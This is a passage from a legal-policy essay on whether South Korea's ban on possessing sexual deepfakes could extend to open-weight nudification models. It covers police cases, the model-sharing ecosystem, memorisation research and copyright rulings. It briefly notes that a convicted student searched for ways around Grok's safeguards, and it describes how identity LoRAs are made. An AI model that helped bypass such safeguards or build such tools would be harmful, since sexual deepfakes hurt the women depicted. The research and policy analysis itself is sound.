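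A count of privately held deepfakes would be more useful than either series, but neither the police nor the regulator can produce one. Researchers could get closer with an anonymous annual survey asking people whether they had viewed or kept a sexual deepfake. Without such data, the figures show only that police recorded fewer deepfake cases in the law's second year than in its first, while more of the material appeared online.

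### How the police find a possessed file

Police usually discover possession while investigating something else. In December 2025, police in Busan got court approval for an undercover investigation of a Telegram room where members were allegedly sharing sexual deepfakes. An investigator joined under a false identity, monitored the room for several months and identified one suspected distributor, a serving police officer in Seoul. Jung Da-hyun (2026) describes the case in *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes*.

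In August 2026, the police searched the officer's belongings and seized his phone under a warrant that cited the distribution of three deepfakes. Forensic analysis then revealed about 5,600 illegal images and videos, including some 2,600 deepfakes, 1,600 items of CSAM and 1,300 illegally filmed videos. The police arrested him in September on charges of possessing, making and distributing such material. They allege that he used AI apps to make more than 400 deepfakes of people he knew, and he has reportedly confessed.

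The possession charge is useful in this case. If he made about 400 of the 2,600 deepfakes, other people may have made the remaining 2,200 or so, and possession is the easiest charge to prove for those. But the three pictures he shared led the police to his phone. If he had only collected deepfakes, the undercover investigator would have had much less reason to single him out.

The defendant in the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on old files fits the same pattern, since he was also charged with selling CSAM. Kim A-rin describes two similar investigations into other illegal material. In May 2026 police apprehended a man for stalking after he repeatedly sent photographs of a former girlfriend to her acquaintances, then found that he also possessed CSAM and illegally filmed material. In August they apprehended another man for producing CSAM and found about 2,000 more items in his possession.

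A seller's records can lead police to people who only bought deepfakes. From 2023 to February 2026, a man in his twenties advertised on social media that he would turn photographs of customers' acquaintances into deepfakes. Police apprehended him and 112 male customers who had sent him photographs and paid for the results. The case is the clearest example of police pursuing demand as well as supply, an announced aim of their second crackdown. The 112 customers make up about 3% of the suspects in that crackdown, though the total presumably includes other buyers. Any who bought before October 2024 can still be charged with possession if they kept the files.

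In other cases prosecutors hardly need the new possession offence. On 9 September 2026 the Seoul Northern District Court sentenced a 30-year-old student to 18 months in prison; prosecutors had asked for three years. Over six months he had used AI to make 1,141 files, putting the faces of seven people, including colleagues in his university laboratory, onto sexual images and videos. The court found no evidence that he had distributed any. Park Han-na (2026) reports in *International student gets 18 months for creating 1,100 deepfakes of colleagues* that the convictions included one for habitually producing such material.

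Before the 2024 amendment, he might have escaped conviction because there was no sign of distribution. The amendment's change to the offence of making was more useful here than its ban on possession. Investigators also found that he had searched for ways around the safeguards of Grok, a commercial chatbot. Someone running an open-weight model without safeguards at home wouldn't need to make such searches, so police would also lose this kind of evidence.

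### Young suspects

At a forum in Seoul in August 2026, Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime team at the Seoul Metropolitan Police Agency, said that many young suspects did not feel they had done anything wrong. Jung Min-ho reports that they treated deepfakes as entertainment to share with friends and told the police they had not realised the offence was serious.

Suspects have an obvious reason to say this, and survey evidence suggests it is only part of the explanation. Baek and Park cite a 2024 education ministry survey in which teenagers recognised that digital sex crimes were wrong, illegal and harmful to victims. Yet in a separate 2023 survey on online abuse, 4.0% of children and teenagers reported committing digital sex crimes, and a further 15.3% reported being both perpetrator and victim. Many may know the rule and break it anyway, perhaps because their friends do or because they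 don't expect anyone to find out.

The penalties are also weaker for young offenders than the statute suggests. In July 2026 police in southern Gyeonggi Province finished investigating eight boys who had made and shared deepfakes of ten girls at their middle school. They sent the four boys aged 14 or over to prosecutors and the four younger ones to the juvenile court, according to Seoul Newspaper's *같은 학교 여학생 사진으로 음란물 제작…중학생 8명 송치* (2026). Children under 14, who are exempt from criminal punishment in South Korea, made up 78 of the 506 people police apprehended over deepfakes in the first ten months of 2024. Speakers at the Seoul forum wanted more education for this reason.

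A ban on keeping nudification models on home computers would be even less likely to deter these suspects. A boy who saves a naked picture of a classmate can see whom it might hurt, but a model file contains no picture, and he may have downloaded it from a public website along with dozens of others. He would have to learn that the file itself was illegal before the ban could deter him. If he already knows and expects to get away with it, a longer sentence will do little while the file stays on his own disk. In the education ministry's survey, 79.8% of the young respondents chose quick and certain punishment as a way to prevent deepfake crimes, but police can't make punishment certain for a file that nobody else knows about.

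### Foreign platforms

Police often depend on foreign companies to identify who posted a deepfake in a chat room. According to figures presented at the forum, they sent 26,697 data requests to foreign messaging services and platform operators and received about 15,466 responses, or 58%. The share of requests that helped to identify someone may be lower, because a response need not contain a name.

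Removing the content is even harder. Kim Byung-joon, who heads the regulator's team for preventing the spread of illegal material, said that overseas sites rarely comply with requests and that South Korea has no practical way to force them. When sites don't comply, the commission asks Korean internet providers to block access, but the original stays online and people can still reach it through other servers.

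Cho wants South Korea to station liaison officers in the countries where the large platforms are based, and to join the Budapest Convention, an international treaty on cybercrime. The Council of Europe invited South Korea to join in 2023. Baek and Park say the convention covers cooperation between national authorities and ways of securing electronic evidence, and that 81 states had ratified it by November 2025. Membership might well raise the 58% figure.

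Platform records would help police less with models on home computers. A platform may have a record of the account, the time and the recipients when someone shares a deepfake, but no company has a record of the pictures someone makes by running an open-weight model at home. The website that hosted the model may have a record of the download, but if that website is abroad, Korean police would again depend on a foreign company's answer. The company might be less willing to help if keeping the model is legal where it operates and the police cannot name a victim. People can also pass the model on by memory stick, which leaves no record with any website.

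Even if a foreign website handed over a complete list of Korean downloaders, police would know only who had once obtained the model, not who still had it or what they had done with it. To find out, they would need to search home computers, and a judge would have to decide whether a download justified the search. In the police officer's case, the warrant was based on three deepfakes that he had allegedly distributed. Downloading a model with many lawful uses would be much weaker grounds for suspicion.

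Undercover work, which produced 877 suspects in the second crackdown, could reach people who sell or swap nudification models in chat rooms, but not someone who downloaded a model from a public website and uses it alone. The police would most likely find that person's model the way they found the officer's 2,600 deepfakes, after seizing the device for another reason. By then they might also have the pictures it made, which are already illegal to keep.

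## How open-weight models come to be used for undressing photographs

A nudification model found on a seized computer is usually the work of several people. Between the model's release and the finished picture, each person who passes it on has little control over what the next person does with it.

| Step | Who acts | What passes on | What they can know | What they can control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
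| Release | Base-model developer | General-purpose weights | Download totals, sometimes who downloaded | Training data and licence terms |
| Adaptation | Fine-tuner | A checkpoint or LoRA | Whose pictures went into it | What it specialises in, and whether to publish it |
| Upload | Host | A public download | Its name, tags, sample pictures and popularity | Whether to list or delete it |
| Packaging | Service operator | Use of the model, but no copy of it | Each photograph, request and payment | Which requests to refuse |
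| Use | User | The picture | Who is in the photograph and whether she agreed | Whether to make, keep or share the picture |

In most cases only the user knows that a particular woman did not consent. The main exception is the identity LoRA, whose trainer must first collect the woman's pictures.

### Release and adaptation

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in 2022, and Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that people were downloading one version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face over 3 million times a month, and one version of Flux 1.1 million times.

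Developers have the most influence over a model before they release it. The makers of Wan, an open-weight video model, say they filtered inappropriate material out of its training data, but other people can fine-tune the model to restore its ability to produce such material (Cui, Wu and Zhang, *From Celebrities to Anyone*, 2026). After release, a developer can still change the licence, which affects companies that want to comply. When Stability AI prohibited sexually explicit uses of its models from 31 July 2025, Civitai withdrew the company's core models from the picture generator on its site (Civitai, *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change*, 2025), but copies on home computers worked as before.

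Adapting a model takes little time. Hawkins and colleagues found uploaders who said they had trained a model of a person on as few as 20 pictures, and a tutorial advertised as a way to do it in 15 minutes.

Fine-tuners know whose pictures they used, but they may not have chosen how sexual the resulting model is. Each training picture needs a caption, and most people let software write it. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) identified the captioning software behind about 11,000 popular models on Civitai. More than 70% of the add-ons matched the vocabulary of Danbooru, an anime image site with many sexually explicit tags. Wagner and Cetinic also prompted Civitai's ten most popular checkpoints with the single word "woman" and got mostly nudes, whereas "man" often produced someone in office clothes. A law that depends on the fine-tuner's intent would be hard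 to apply to such models, which tend to produce nudity even if nobody designed them to.

Some fine-tuners work to order. Civitai let users post "bounties", paid requests that other users competed to fulfil. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) analysed 4,847 bounties posted from October 2023 to January 2025. Of these, 2,984 asked for a LoRA, which can produce any number of pictures, and 1,475 asked for an image. The study confirmed 323 requests for the likeness of a real person, 289 of them for a woman. Only 24 of the 323 were openly explicit. Explicit bounties of all kinds paid $6 on average, so someone with no technical skill could commission a custom tool for a few dollars.

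### What the labels on a host's website reveal

A host knows more about an adapted model than the base-model developer does, because the uploader names it, tags it and adds sample pictures. Hawkins and colleagues used this information to count models of identifiable people. They began with every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022. Four in five were LoRAs. Uploaders used the tag loosely, as at least one model depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

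The researchers then examined 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face, excluding those with few downloads. Based on names and descriptions, they classed about 2,080 as models of an identifiable person, and 96% of these depicted women. Of the Flux LoRAs uploaded to Civitai in December 2024, 44% were of real people. Wagner and Cetinic used Civitai's "person of interest" flag instead and counted 33,804 flagged add-ons, or 15% of all add-ons on the site in January 2025.

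These counts show how easily anyone could get a tool for depicting a particular woman, but not how often people used one to make sexual deepfakes. Hawkins and colleagues generated no pictures, for ethical reasons, and inferred each model's purpose from its label. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy", but fewer than 130 "nude" or "nsfw". The low number is weak evidence that few models were meant for sexual images, because Civitai prohibited showing real people in sexual contexts and uploaders had good reason to avoid those words. The "sexy" tag is also weak evidence of a model's purpose, since someone might use it for a model that produces red-carpet portraits.

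Downloads are also a poor measure of use, because a person may download a hundred models without running any of them, or make thousands of pictures with just one. The study couldn't count files that people share privately. Those probably include most models of classmates and colleagues, since someone who trains a LoRA on photographs of a person they know has little to gain from publishing it under that person's name.

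Even an accurate label can hide what a file contributes. One of the 30 most popular add-ons on Civitai, with 363,060 downloads, had "Nudify" in its name but was not a model of anyone in particular. An identity LoRA may contain a woman's face but nothing sexual. A user who has both can combine them. Mai and colleagues warn that investigators may find several such components on a device without being able to call any one of them the generator.

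### The commercial services

Most people who want to undress a photograph probably never handle any of these files. In March 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches online harms, found 181 websites that would turn an uploaded photograph of a real person into a sexual image or video. ISD's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) puts their combined traffic at 40.1 million unique visitors a month. That overstates how many people use nudification, because many visitors presumably tried more than one site. ISD also counted face-swap sites, clothes-changing tools and general image editors that lacked safeguards, and some of their visitors wanted something harmless. But even a quarter of that traffic would be 10 million a month, while the celebrity models on Civitai took 26 months to reach 14.9 million downloads.

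The services are cheap and simple to use. They typically offer one to five free pictures, then sell credits or subscriptions. Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) audited 20 such websites in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* and found features ranging from removing clothes to placing the person in a sexual position. Cui and colleagues, who summarise the audit, give the lowest price as $0.06 a picture. Of the 163 sites that ISD could reach from the United Kingdom, only two checked that users were over 18. This helps explain why so many of the suspects in South Korea are teenagers.

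The sites are also easy to find. A quarter of the visits to the ten busiest came from unpaid search results. Ding and colleagues cite an audit in which Google, Yahoo and Bing each returned at least one route to a nudification app within the first 20 results for terms such as "undress app". Another 5.8 million visits in three months came from social media, led by YouTube and X.

Many operators could refuse abusive requests but do not. Mai and colleagues describe a test by Daffalla, Chao and Zeng of 155 face-swap services, in which 70% allowed a face to be put on a nude image and 30% had a safeguard that blocked this. The operators are also hard to find. ISD examined 28 of the busier nudification sites and found signs that the same people were running several of them. One company was registered in both England and Belize, and its terms of service were governed by Estonian law.

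It is still unclear how many services run on open-weight models. ISD writes that nudification tools are typically built on models such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, but its survey of the 181 sites covered traffic, payments and hosting, not which model each site uses. According to an article published by USENIX, a computing association, some sites claim to have sold AI-generated nudes since 2018, four years before Stable Diffusion existed. If that is true, part of the trade began without today's open-weight models and might survive without them.

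Companies can also provide nudification through models they keep on their own servers, as xAI did with Grok. ISD counted more than 428,000 posts made on X between November 2025 and 1 April 2026 in which users asked the chatbot to change a woman's clothes or appearance. xAI limited access to paying users on 9 January and added safeguards against undressing on 14 January. Grok then appears to have stopped complying, although people still posted 15,000 such requests in March. xAI could restrict every user within days, which no developer can do once people have downloaded a model's weights.

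### What people make and ask for on 4chan

Download counts and website traffic show only what people could be making, so Cui and colleagues collected threads from 4chan, an anonymous forum, between 27 January and 8 March 2026 to see what people actually make. The threads came from a board where users post photographs of women and ask others to turn them into sexual images or videos.

The researchers collected 49,874 files and used software to pick out the sexual images, then the AI-generated ones among them. They used a separate detector to look for real photographs in which only the clothing had been changed. They counted all 8,203 videos because over 98% of a sample of 200 were AI-generated sexual content. With 15,902 images, the total came to 24,105 items.

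In 55.8% of the items the target was not a celebrity, even though the researchers counted anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform as a celebrity. They compare this with 4.7% in earlier work, but much of that work studied a website that allowed only celebrities as targets, so part of the gap reflects a difference between websites rather than a change over time. The 55.8% is also imprecise, because the software that recognised celebrities was right 88% of the time in a test of 100 images. The sorting did not establish that the person in an AI-generated picture existed, so an invented woman would have counted as a non-celebrity.

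The 16,876 requests that the researchers identified are better evidence. Three-quarters were for someone who was not a celebrity, and requesters usually attached an ordinary photograph of the person. Some said they wanted pictures of people they knew.

Cui and colleagues used a commercial detector to estimate which model had produced each item. It attributed 66.5% of the videos to Wan. Among images, the Stable Diffusion family led with 42.7% according to the paper's abstract (42.4% in its main text), followed by Flux with 15.3%. The image percentages cover only fully AI-generated images. The researchers excluded 2,363 photographs in which AI had replaced only the clothing, because the detector could not reliably attribute them. These are the closest match to undressing a photograph, and the models that produced them are unknown. An attribution to Wan also doesn't show whether someone ran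 the model at home or paid a website to run it.

The leading image model, SDXL, accounted for 36.4% of celebrity images but only 18.2% of the others. Cui and colleagues attribute the difference to the many SDXL add-ons that people have made for particular celebrities. To target someone else, a user can give an editing or video model a single photograph of her, without an add-on trained on her face. If they are right, the identity LoRAs that dominate the counts on Civitai are less relevant to the classmates and colleagues targeted in the Korean cases. A law limited to models of named people would be easier to apply, but it would miss many of the tools that people use against ordinary victims.

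Many more people ask for pictures than are known to produce them. Only 61 users with a recognisable name posted five or more items, and together they posted 4,981, about a fifth of the total. The busiest posted 780. It is unclear who made the rest, because 91% of posts on the board are anonymous. The researchers matched 22.6% of requests to a response, and probably missed some matches because they relied on recognising faces.

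The busiest producers also influence what others ask for. When the most active one opened a new thread, the number of requests on the board rose. Some accepted only requests for pictures of women the requester knew personally, and a few asked for the woman's name and her relationship to the requester. Others advertised private commissions on Discord or Telegram, and 17 of the 61 taught people how to make the pictures themselves. Removing a few of them might reduce demand as well as supply, unless the people they have taught take their place.

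### Who ends up with a model

People who ask a stranger on 4chan for a picture never possess a model, and neither do users of the Telegram bots. A ban on possessing models would apply to the stranger who makes the picture, but not to the person who requests it. It would also apply to people who make pictures at home for themselves, but none of these studies can measure how many people do this.

Each route leaves different evidence. People who use a service give its operator a photograph and usually some form of payment, as the Korean deepfake seller's 112 customers did. This evidence is getting weaker, however. ISD found sites that route card payments through cryptocurrency companies, and others that accept Telegram Stars, a currency sold through Apple's and Google's app stores.

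Someone who runs a model at home leaves no such trail, but their devices may hold evidence besides the model and the pictures. Some developers design their models to add an invisible watermark to each image. Mai and colleagues suggest that this could help police distinguish pictures the owner of a seized computer made from those the owner downloaded. Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning removes the watermark.

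### Civitai's ban and the copies that survived it

In May 2025 Civitai, by then the largest site of its kind, removed all models of real people. It had prohibited bounties for depictions of real people in August 2024, with little effect. Ghosh and colleagues found that Civitai's standard warning about using a real person's likeness was missing from 42% of the requests for explicit depictions of real people, compared with 14% of the others.

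The pressure for a wider ban came mostly from card payment processors. Civitai first banned several kinds of extreme content, stopped people earning money from depictions of real people and made such material harder to find, the technology news site 404 Media reported in *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. This did not satisfy its payment processor, and card payments would stop on 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

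On 22 May Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image based on a real person, famous or not, even if the content was innocent. Its notice, *Policy Update* (2025), calls the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". The payment companies set the deadline, but Civitai may also have been responding to regulation. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, by 404 Media, reports that the company also blamed stricter regulation and named the Take It Down Act, a new American law on intimate images.

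Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models. Some users had begun copying them earlier that month, when they saw a change coming, and Civitai gave uploaders a short period to retrieve their files, which allowed the copying to continue. By July more than 5,000 of the models were on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The uploaders had given them names such as "Test model", and a separate website listed what each file was. A survey based on names and tags, like the one by Hawkins and colleagues, would have missed them.

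Hugging Face did not respond to 404 Media's questions, and it is unclear whether the models broke its rules. Hawkins and colleagues quote a policy against content published without the consent of the people it represents, and conclude that models of real people probably violate it. 404 Media found only a rule on sexual content, and nothing that explicitly forbade such models. They may have read different versions of the policy.

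The copies were still in circulation in 2026. Cui and colleagues collected 1,451 models on 4chan whose publishers described them as explicit. Almost all the links led to a single archive, and the original host had deleted 63% of the archived models at least once. In a paper published in January 2026, Ghosh and colleagues report that requests for real people were still on Civitai at the time of writing.

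The ban may well still have deterred casual users who had found such models through an ordinary search on Civitai. The copies on Hugging Face amounted to about a tenth of what Civitai had deleted, and finding one required knowing about the archive. Nobody has measured whether casual users gave up, or whether people made fewer sexual deepfakes afterwards. The ban could not affect the millions of copies people had already downloaded.

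Screening models before publication is more promising. Hawkins and colleagues report that Civitai had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM, and they found no models on the site for making realistic pictures of minors. Hosts could also share digital fingerprints of the files they delete so that others can block exact copies. But any change to a file gives it a new fingerprint, so this would stop only people who upload the file unaltered.

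### Lawful uses of the same files

Most adapted models have no obvious connection with nudification. About 84% of the 15,349 models in the sample that Hawkins and colleagues labelled appeared from their names and descriptions to be neither sexual nor models of a real person. Half of the models in Wagner and Cetinic's collection were tagged "character", and a third were tagged "anime". The most popular add-on helps users avoid common flaws in their pictures, whether they are making a landscape or a sexual deepfake. People also use image models in architecture, animation, education and advertising, and ISD notes that the fashion industry uses clothes-changing tools.

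Models of real people have lawful uses too. The models Civitai deleted included two of Vladimir Putin, which 404 Media points out someone might want for satire. Civitai's rule made no exception for satire, so it was simple to apply but also removed models that threatened nobody's sexual privacy.

Not all explicit models are abusive. Many produce only imaginary adults, whom Article 14-2 does not cover. An adult performer could train a LoRA on her own pictures and sell the results, and a model that renders the unclothed body accurately could help a medical illustrator, although none of these studies counts such uses. A host cannot tell from the file whether the person depicted agreed. Ghosh and colleagues found three bounties whose posters said they wanted a model or picture of themselves. In a fourth, other users questioned the ethics of the request, and the poster replied that the woman in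 the pictures was the poster's wife. Civitai had no way for her to confirm this.

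## Whether a model file can count as the images it can produce

The quickest way to extend the Korean offence to models would be to treat the weights as a stored form of the pictures they can produce. South Korea would then need no new law, because anyone who keeps a nudification model would already possess sexual deepfakes.

### Data that someone can convert into an image

A rule in British and American guidance seems to support counting a model file as the images it can produce. Mai and colleagues report that the US Department of Justice counts "data that can be converted into a visual image" as CSAM. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, likewise treats data that can be converted into a photograph or film as a photograph or film. The rule stops people from escaping the law by keeping illegal pictures in another format. Ofcom also includes web links to such pictures, but its guidance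 concerns the duties of online platforms, not private possession.

A zip file of a picture fits the rule well. The zip program replaces repeated patterns in the picture's data with shorter codes, and the unzip program reverses this exactly, so everyone who opens the file gets the same picture. The file, rather than the unzip program, contains everything that distinguishes this picture from others.

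The picture a nudification model produces depends on its weights, the prompt, the random noise it starts from and the photograph to alter. Mai and colleagues contrast a zip file, which corresponds to one definite image, with weights, which encode a function learned from training data. The fact that matters most to the law is who appears in the picture, and that comes from the photograph. Before a user uploads a colleague's photograph, the model on his laptop may hold no information about her.

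A rule that treats the ability to produce a picture as storing it needs a limit. Without one, an unaltered copy of Stable Diffusion would contain sexual pictures of everyone whose photograph a user might upload, including children. Millions of people would possess an unlimited number of illegal images without having made any, and a court could not count the images for sentencing. As a limit, Mai and colleagues suggest asking whether someone can recover a specific image from the weights.

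The case is harder to classify when a user deletes a deepfake but keeps the model, the photograph, the prompt and the seed, which is the number image programs usually use to generate the starting noise. The same seed gives the same noise, so he could regenerate the picture whenever he wanted. Together the four items determine one picture, and a British or American prosecutor could plausibly call them convertible data. But this argument applies only to the four together, and the model's role among them is closer to the unzip program's than to the zip file's.

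### Recovering training pictures from a model

Models sometimes reproduce a picture from their training data almost exactly, which researchers call memorisation. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues demonstrated this for Stable Diffusion in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023). They searched the training data for near-duplicate images, because a model is far more likely to memorise a picture that appears many times in that data. They then generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated images, using different random noise each time.

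Normally, different noise leads to different pictures. If many of the 500 came out almost identical, the model was probably reproducing something it had memorised, and the researchers could compare the result with the original. They found 109 near copies, or about one for every 3,200 training images tested, although they had chosen the images most likely to have been memorised.

The size of the file helps explain why memorisation is rare. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (2023) puts Stable Diffusion's training set at two billion images, almost a third of them near duplicates. If the weights fill four gigabytes, that is two bytes per image, less than a single pixel of an uncompressed colour picture needs. The model cannot have stored every image, though it can still have stored a few. Heavy duplication appears to be necessary for memorisation but not sufficient,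 according to the same study. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) reports that when the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 removed near duplicates from their training data, the number of potentially memorised images fell to a fifth. A photograph that a woman posted once on social media is therefore unlikely to be recoverable from a base model.

Small LoRAs may be different. Someone who trains a LoRA on 20 pictures may train on each one a hundred times, which has much the same effect as duplication. A LoRA also has far more room for each picture. At 50 megabytes, it has 2.5 megabytes per picture, about the size of an ordinary photograph, although training doesn't necessarily use that space to store the pictures.

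*A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024) trained LoRAs on only three images and prompted them with the training captions. The LoRAs produced memorised versions of the originals, which were artworks and photographs of buildings. The paper did not run this test on its LoRAs trained on 15 images, a number closer to what people use for an identity LoRA. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) studies extraction from fine-tuned models more generally, including publicly shared LoRAs trained on 14, 22 and 138 images. It also tests extraction with an empty prompt, which matters because police who seize a LoRA may not know the captions.

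All these methods recover pictures by running the model. Reading the weights directly has revealed less. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) estimates how many images a LoRA was trained on but does not recover them. Mai and colleagues cite one study that partly reconstructed training images of a person from LoRA weights alone, but the method requires substantial knowledge of the training data. They add that most research on memorisation has covered language models and base models, and has focused on privacy and copyright rather than sexual images. Many LoRAs made from sexual deepfakes would quite possibly return near copies of them, but nobody has measured how many.

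### Illegal training pictures and illegal output

Suppose a student trains a LoRA on 20 nude composites of a classmate. Each composite is itself a sexual deepfake, so any near copy the LoRA produces is a near copy of an illegal picture. If he instead trains it on 20 of her holiday photographs, memorisation might reproduce those photographs, which are legal to keep. There is no sexual deepfake for any file to be a copy of until he combines the LoRA with a model that can render nudity and prompts it for a sexual picture of her.

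The same is true of editing models that work from a single photograph, since they need no training on pictures of the victim. Better techniques for extracting training data would not change their legal position.

Even the first LoRA would not be illegal merely because the student used illegal pictures to make it. A court would still have to find those pictures in the finished file. Two courts faced the same problem in copyright cases in November 2025.

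### The London and Munich rulings

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the use of its pictures to train Stable Diffusion. *Getty vs Stability AI copyright ruling UK* (Tobitt, 2025) reports that Getty dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Getty still argued that the model was an "infringing copy", which British law forbids people to import or deal in. *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (Sookman, 2025) explains that Getty considered it enough that making the weights in Britain would have infringed copyright, and did not try to show that the weights contained any of its photographs.

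Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument in the High Court's *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* on 4 November 2025. She accepted that an infringing copy could be intangible, such as a file, but held that it had to be a copy. Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* quotes the passage in which she asks whether a model becomes an infringing copy because its weights were exposed to infringing copies during training. She answered that it does not. By her reasoning, the student's first LoRA would not become an illegal picture just because someone used illegal pictures to make it.

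However, the ruling is poor evidence about what weights contain. *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, notes that both sides agreed the weights stored no visual information from the training images, so the judge did not have to consider anything like the 109 near copies.

A week later, a court in Munich did have to decide what was in a model. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics. LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) largely upheld the claim. GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT for the words of each song, with online search switched off, and received clearly recognisable lyrics. The judges thought the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence.

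OpenAI objected that users can provoke a model into producing almost anything. It demonstrated this by giving the chatbot a riddle of 13 questions whose one-word answers together formed lines from two of the songs. The court thought the riddle helped GEMA's case, because it showed how much a user has to supply when the model is not reproducing a memorised text. By the same comparison, most of the information in a particular deepfake came from the model if a short prompt returns it, but much of it came from the user if they had to supply the victim's photograph and describe the scene.

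The Munich judges then held that the memorised lyrics were reproductions inside the model. German law treats any physical fixation of a work as a reproduction if people can perceive the work through it, even if they need a device to do so. The court compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards part of a recording, and to a type of JPEG that scatters the information about a picture through the file. GEMA therefore did not have to show where in the weights each song was, and it would not have mattered if the lyrics had been difficult to extract. On 31 July 2026 LG München I (2026) also ruled against Suno, whose model generates music, over six compositions.

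The Suno ruling conflicts less with the London one than The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) suggests in describing it as a direct contradiction. Both courts looked for a copy in the model. In London the parties agreed that there was none, while in Munich the claimant had got the lyrics out. A British claimant who could get its photographs out of a model with a simple prompt would have a much stronger case than Getty did.

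Neither dispute is over. Getty received permission in December 2025 to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in late 2026. The official text of the OpenAI judgment lists an appeal to Munich's higher regional court.

### How far the copyright reasoning carries

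The Munich court relied on an EU copyright directive that protects authors against reproduction by any means and in any form, and it read those words broadly because the directive is meant to provide a high level of protection. A criminal court has to give the defendant the benefit of the narrower reading. A ruling that a model is *not* a copy is therefore easier to apply in criminal law than a ruling that it is, because a prosecutor will struggle to send someone to prison for keeping weights that do not count as a copy even under a generous civil rule.

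A victory for Getty on appeal would not help a Korean prosecutor much either. Getty argues that British law can treat something as an infringing copy even if nobody has made an actual copy, which depends on the wording of a British copyright statute. The method of proof used in Munich is more transferable, because investigators could enter a simple prompt and compare the results with known originals, whatever the legal consequences of a match.

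The Supreme Court of Korea (2025) restated on 4 September 2025, in case 2025do7058, that courts must interpret criminal statutes strictly and may not stretch the wording or extend it by analogy to a defendant's disadvantage. The case concerned another article of the sexual violence statute, which forbids anyone to publish details that identify "a victim under paragraph 1". Paragraph 1 applies to officials who investigate or try sexual crimes. The court concluded that the publication ban protects only victims whose cases have reached investigation or trial, and it upheld the defendant's acquittal on that charge.

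The judges acknowledged that the article exists to spare victims further harm, which would have been a good reason to protect all of them. But they followed its wording, and pointed out that the National Assembly had used broader language in the statute that protects children. A court would probably also follow the wording if a prosecutor argued that nudification models harm women just as deepfakes do.

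### Which files Article 14-2 could reach

The possession offence applies to an edited, composite or processed item, or a copy of one, as the Supreme Court set out in its 2026 ruling on old files. A zip file of deepfakes is a copy in the ordinary sense, so Korean courts hardly need a separate rule on convertible data. Model weights are harder to bring within the offence. Even if training counts as processing the photographs used, the result must be in a form that can arouse sexual desire or shame, and a table of numbers is not in such a form. The court's 2023 decision on links is another obstacle, because if a man does not possess 1,125 existing files that he could download through a link, he can hardly possess a picture that nobody has made yet.

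| File | What a user can get out of it | Existing possession offence |
|---|---|---|
| Zip file of sexual deepfakes | The same deepfakes | Applies |
| Base model or general editing model | New pictures that depend on the user's prompt and photograph | Does not apply |
| Identity LoRA trained on ordinary photographs | New pictures, perhaps near copies of lawful ones | Does not apply |
| LoRA trained on sexual deepfakes that returns no near copies | New pictures of the same person | Probably does not apply |
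| LoRA trained on sexual deepfakes that returns near copies from a simple prompt | Near copies of the deepfakes | Arguable |

The only model file that a prosecutor could reasonably argue counts as images is a LoRA that generates near copies of existing deepfakes. The prosecutor could say that small differences from the original should not matter, since a deepfake saved again at lower quality is still a copy. The defence could reply that the LoRA produces nothing without a base model, and that each near copy is a new picture that did not exist until someone ran the two together. A court might well accept this defence because of the rule against extending criminal law by analogy.

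Proof would also be difficult. Investigators would need the original deepfakes for comparison, and running the LoRA could create new sexual images of the victim. If the originals were on the same computer, prosecutors could charge the owner with possessing those instead. The argument is therefore useful mainly against someone who downloaded the LoRA but never had the originals. That person would probably also have to know that the file could reproduce existing deepfakes, and many people who download a LoRA know only that it can make new ones.

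## Whether the reasons for punishing possession of images apply to tools

The existing Korean offence covers hardly any model files, so a legislature that wants to punish people for keeping them needs a new offence and a justification for it. Courts and scholars usually give four reasons for punishing possession of abusive images. Keeping or viewing an image wrongs the person shown. Buyers and viewers create demand for more images. Prosecutors can prove possession even when they cannot prove who made the image. The makers are often anonymous or abroad, so the police may only be able to reach the people who keep copies.

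The US Supreme Court used versions of most of these reasons in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), which upheld a state ban on possessing sexual pictures of children. The Court said that such pictures permanently record the abuse and continue to harm the child. It also thought that banning possession would shrink the market, and that police could not stop the trade by pursuing only producers and distributors because it had gone so far underground.

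### The wrong to the person shown

A man who keeps a sexual deepfake of a colleague is using her sexually against her will, which wrongs her even if she never learns of it, just as secretly filming her undressing would. A general nudification model on his laptop does not depict her or anyone else. If he never runs it, she has no more reason to complain about it than any other woman.

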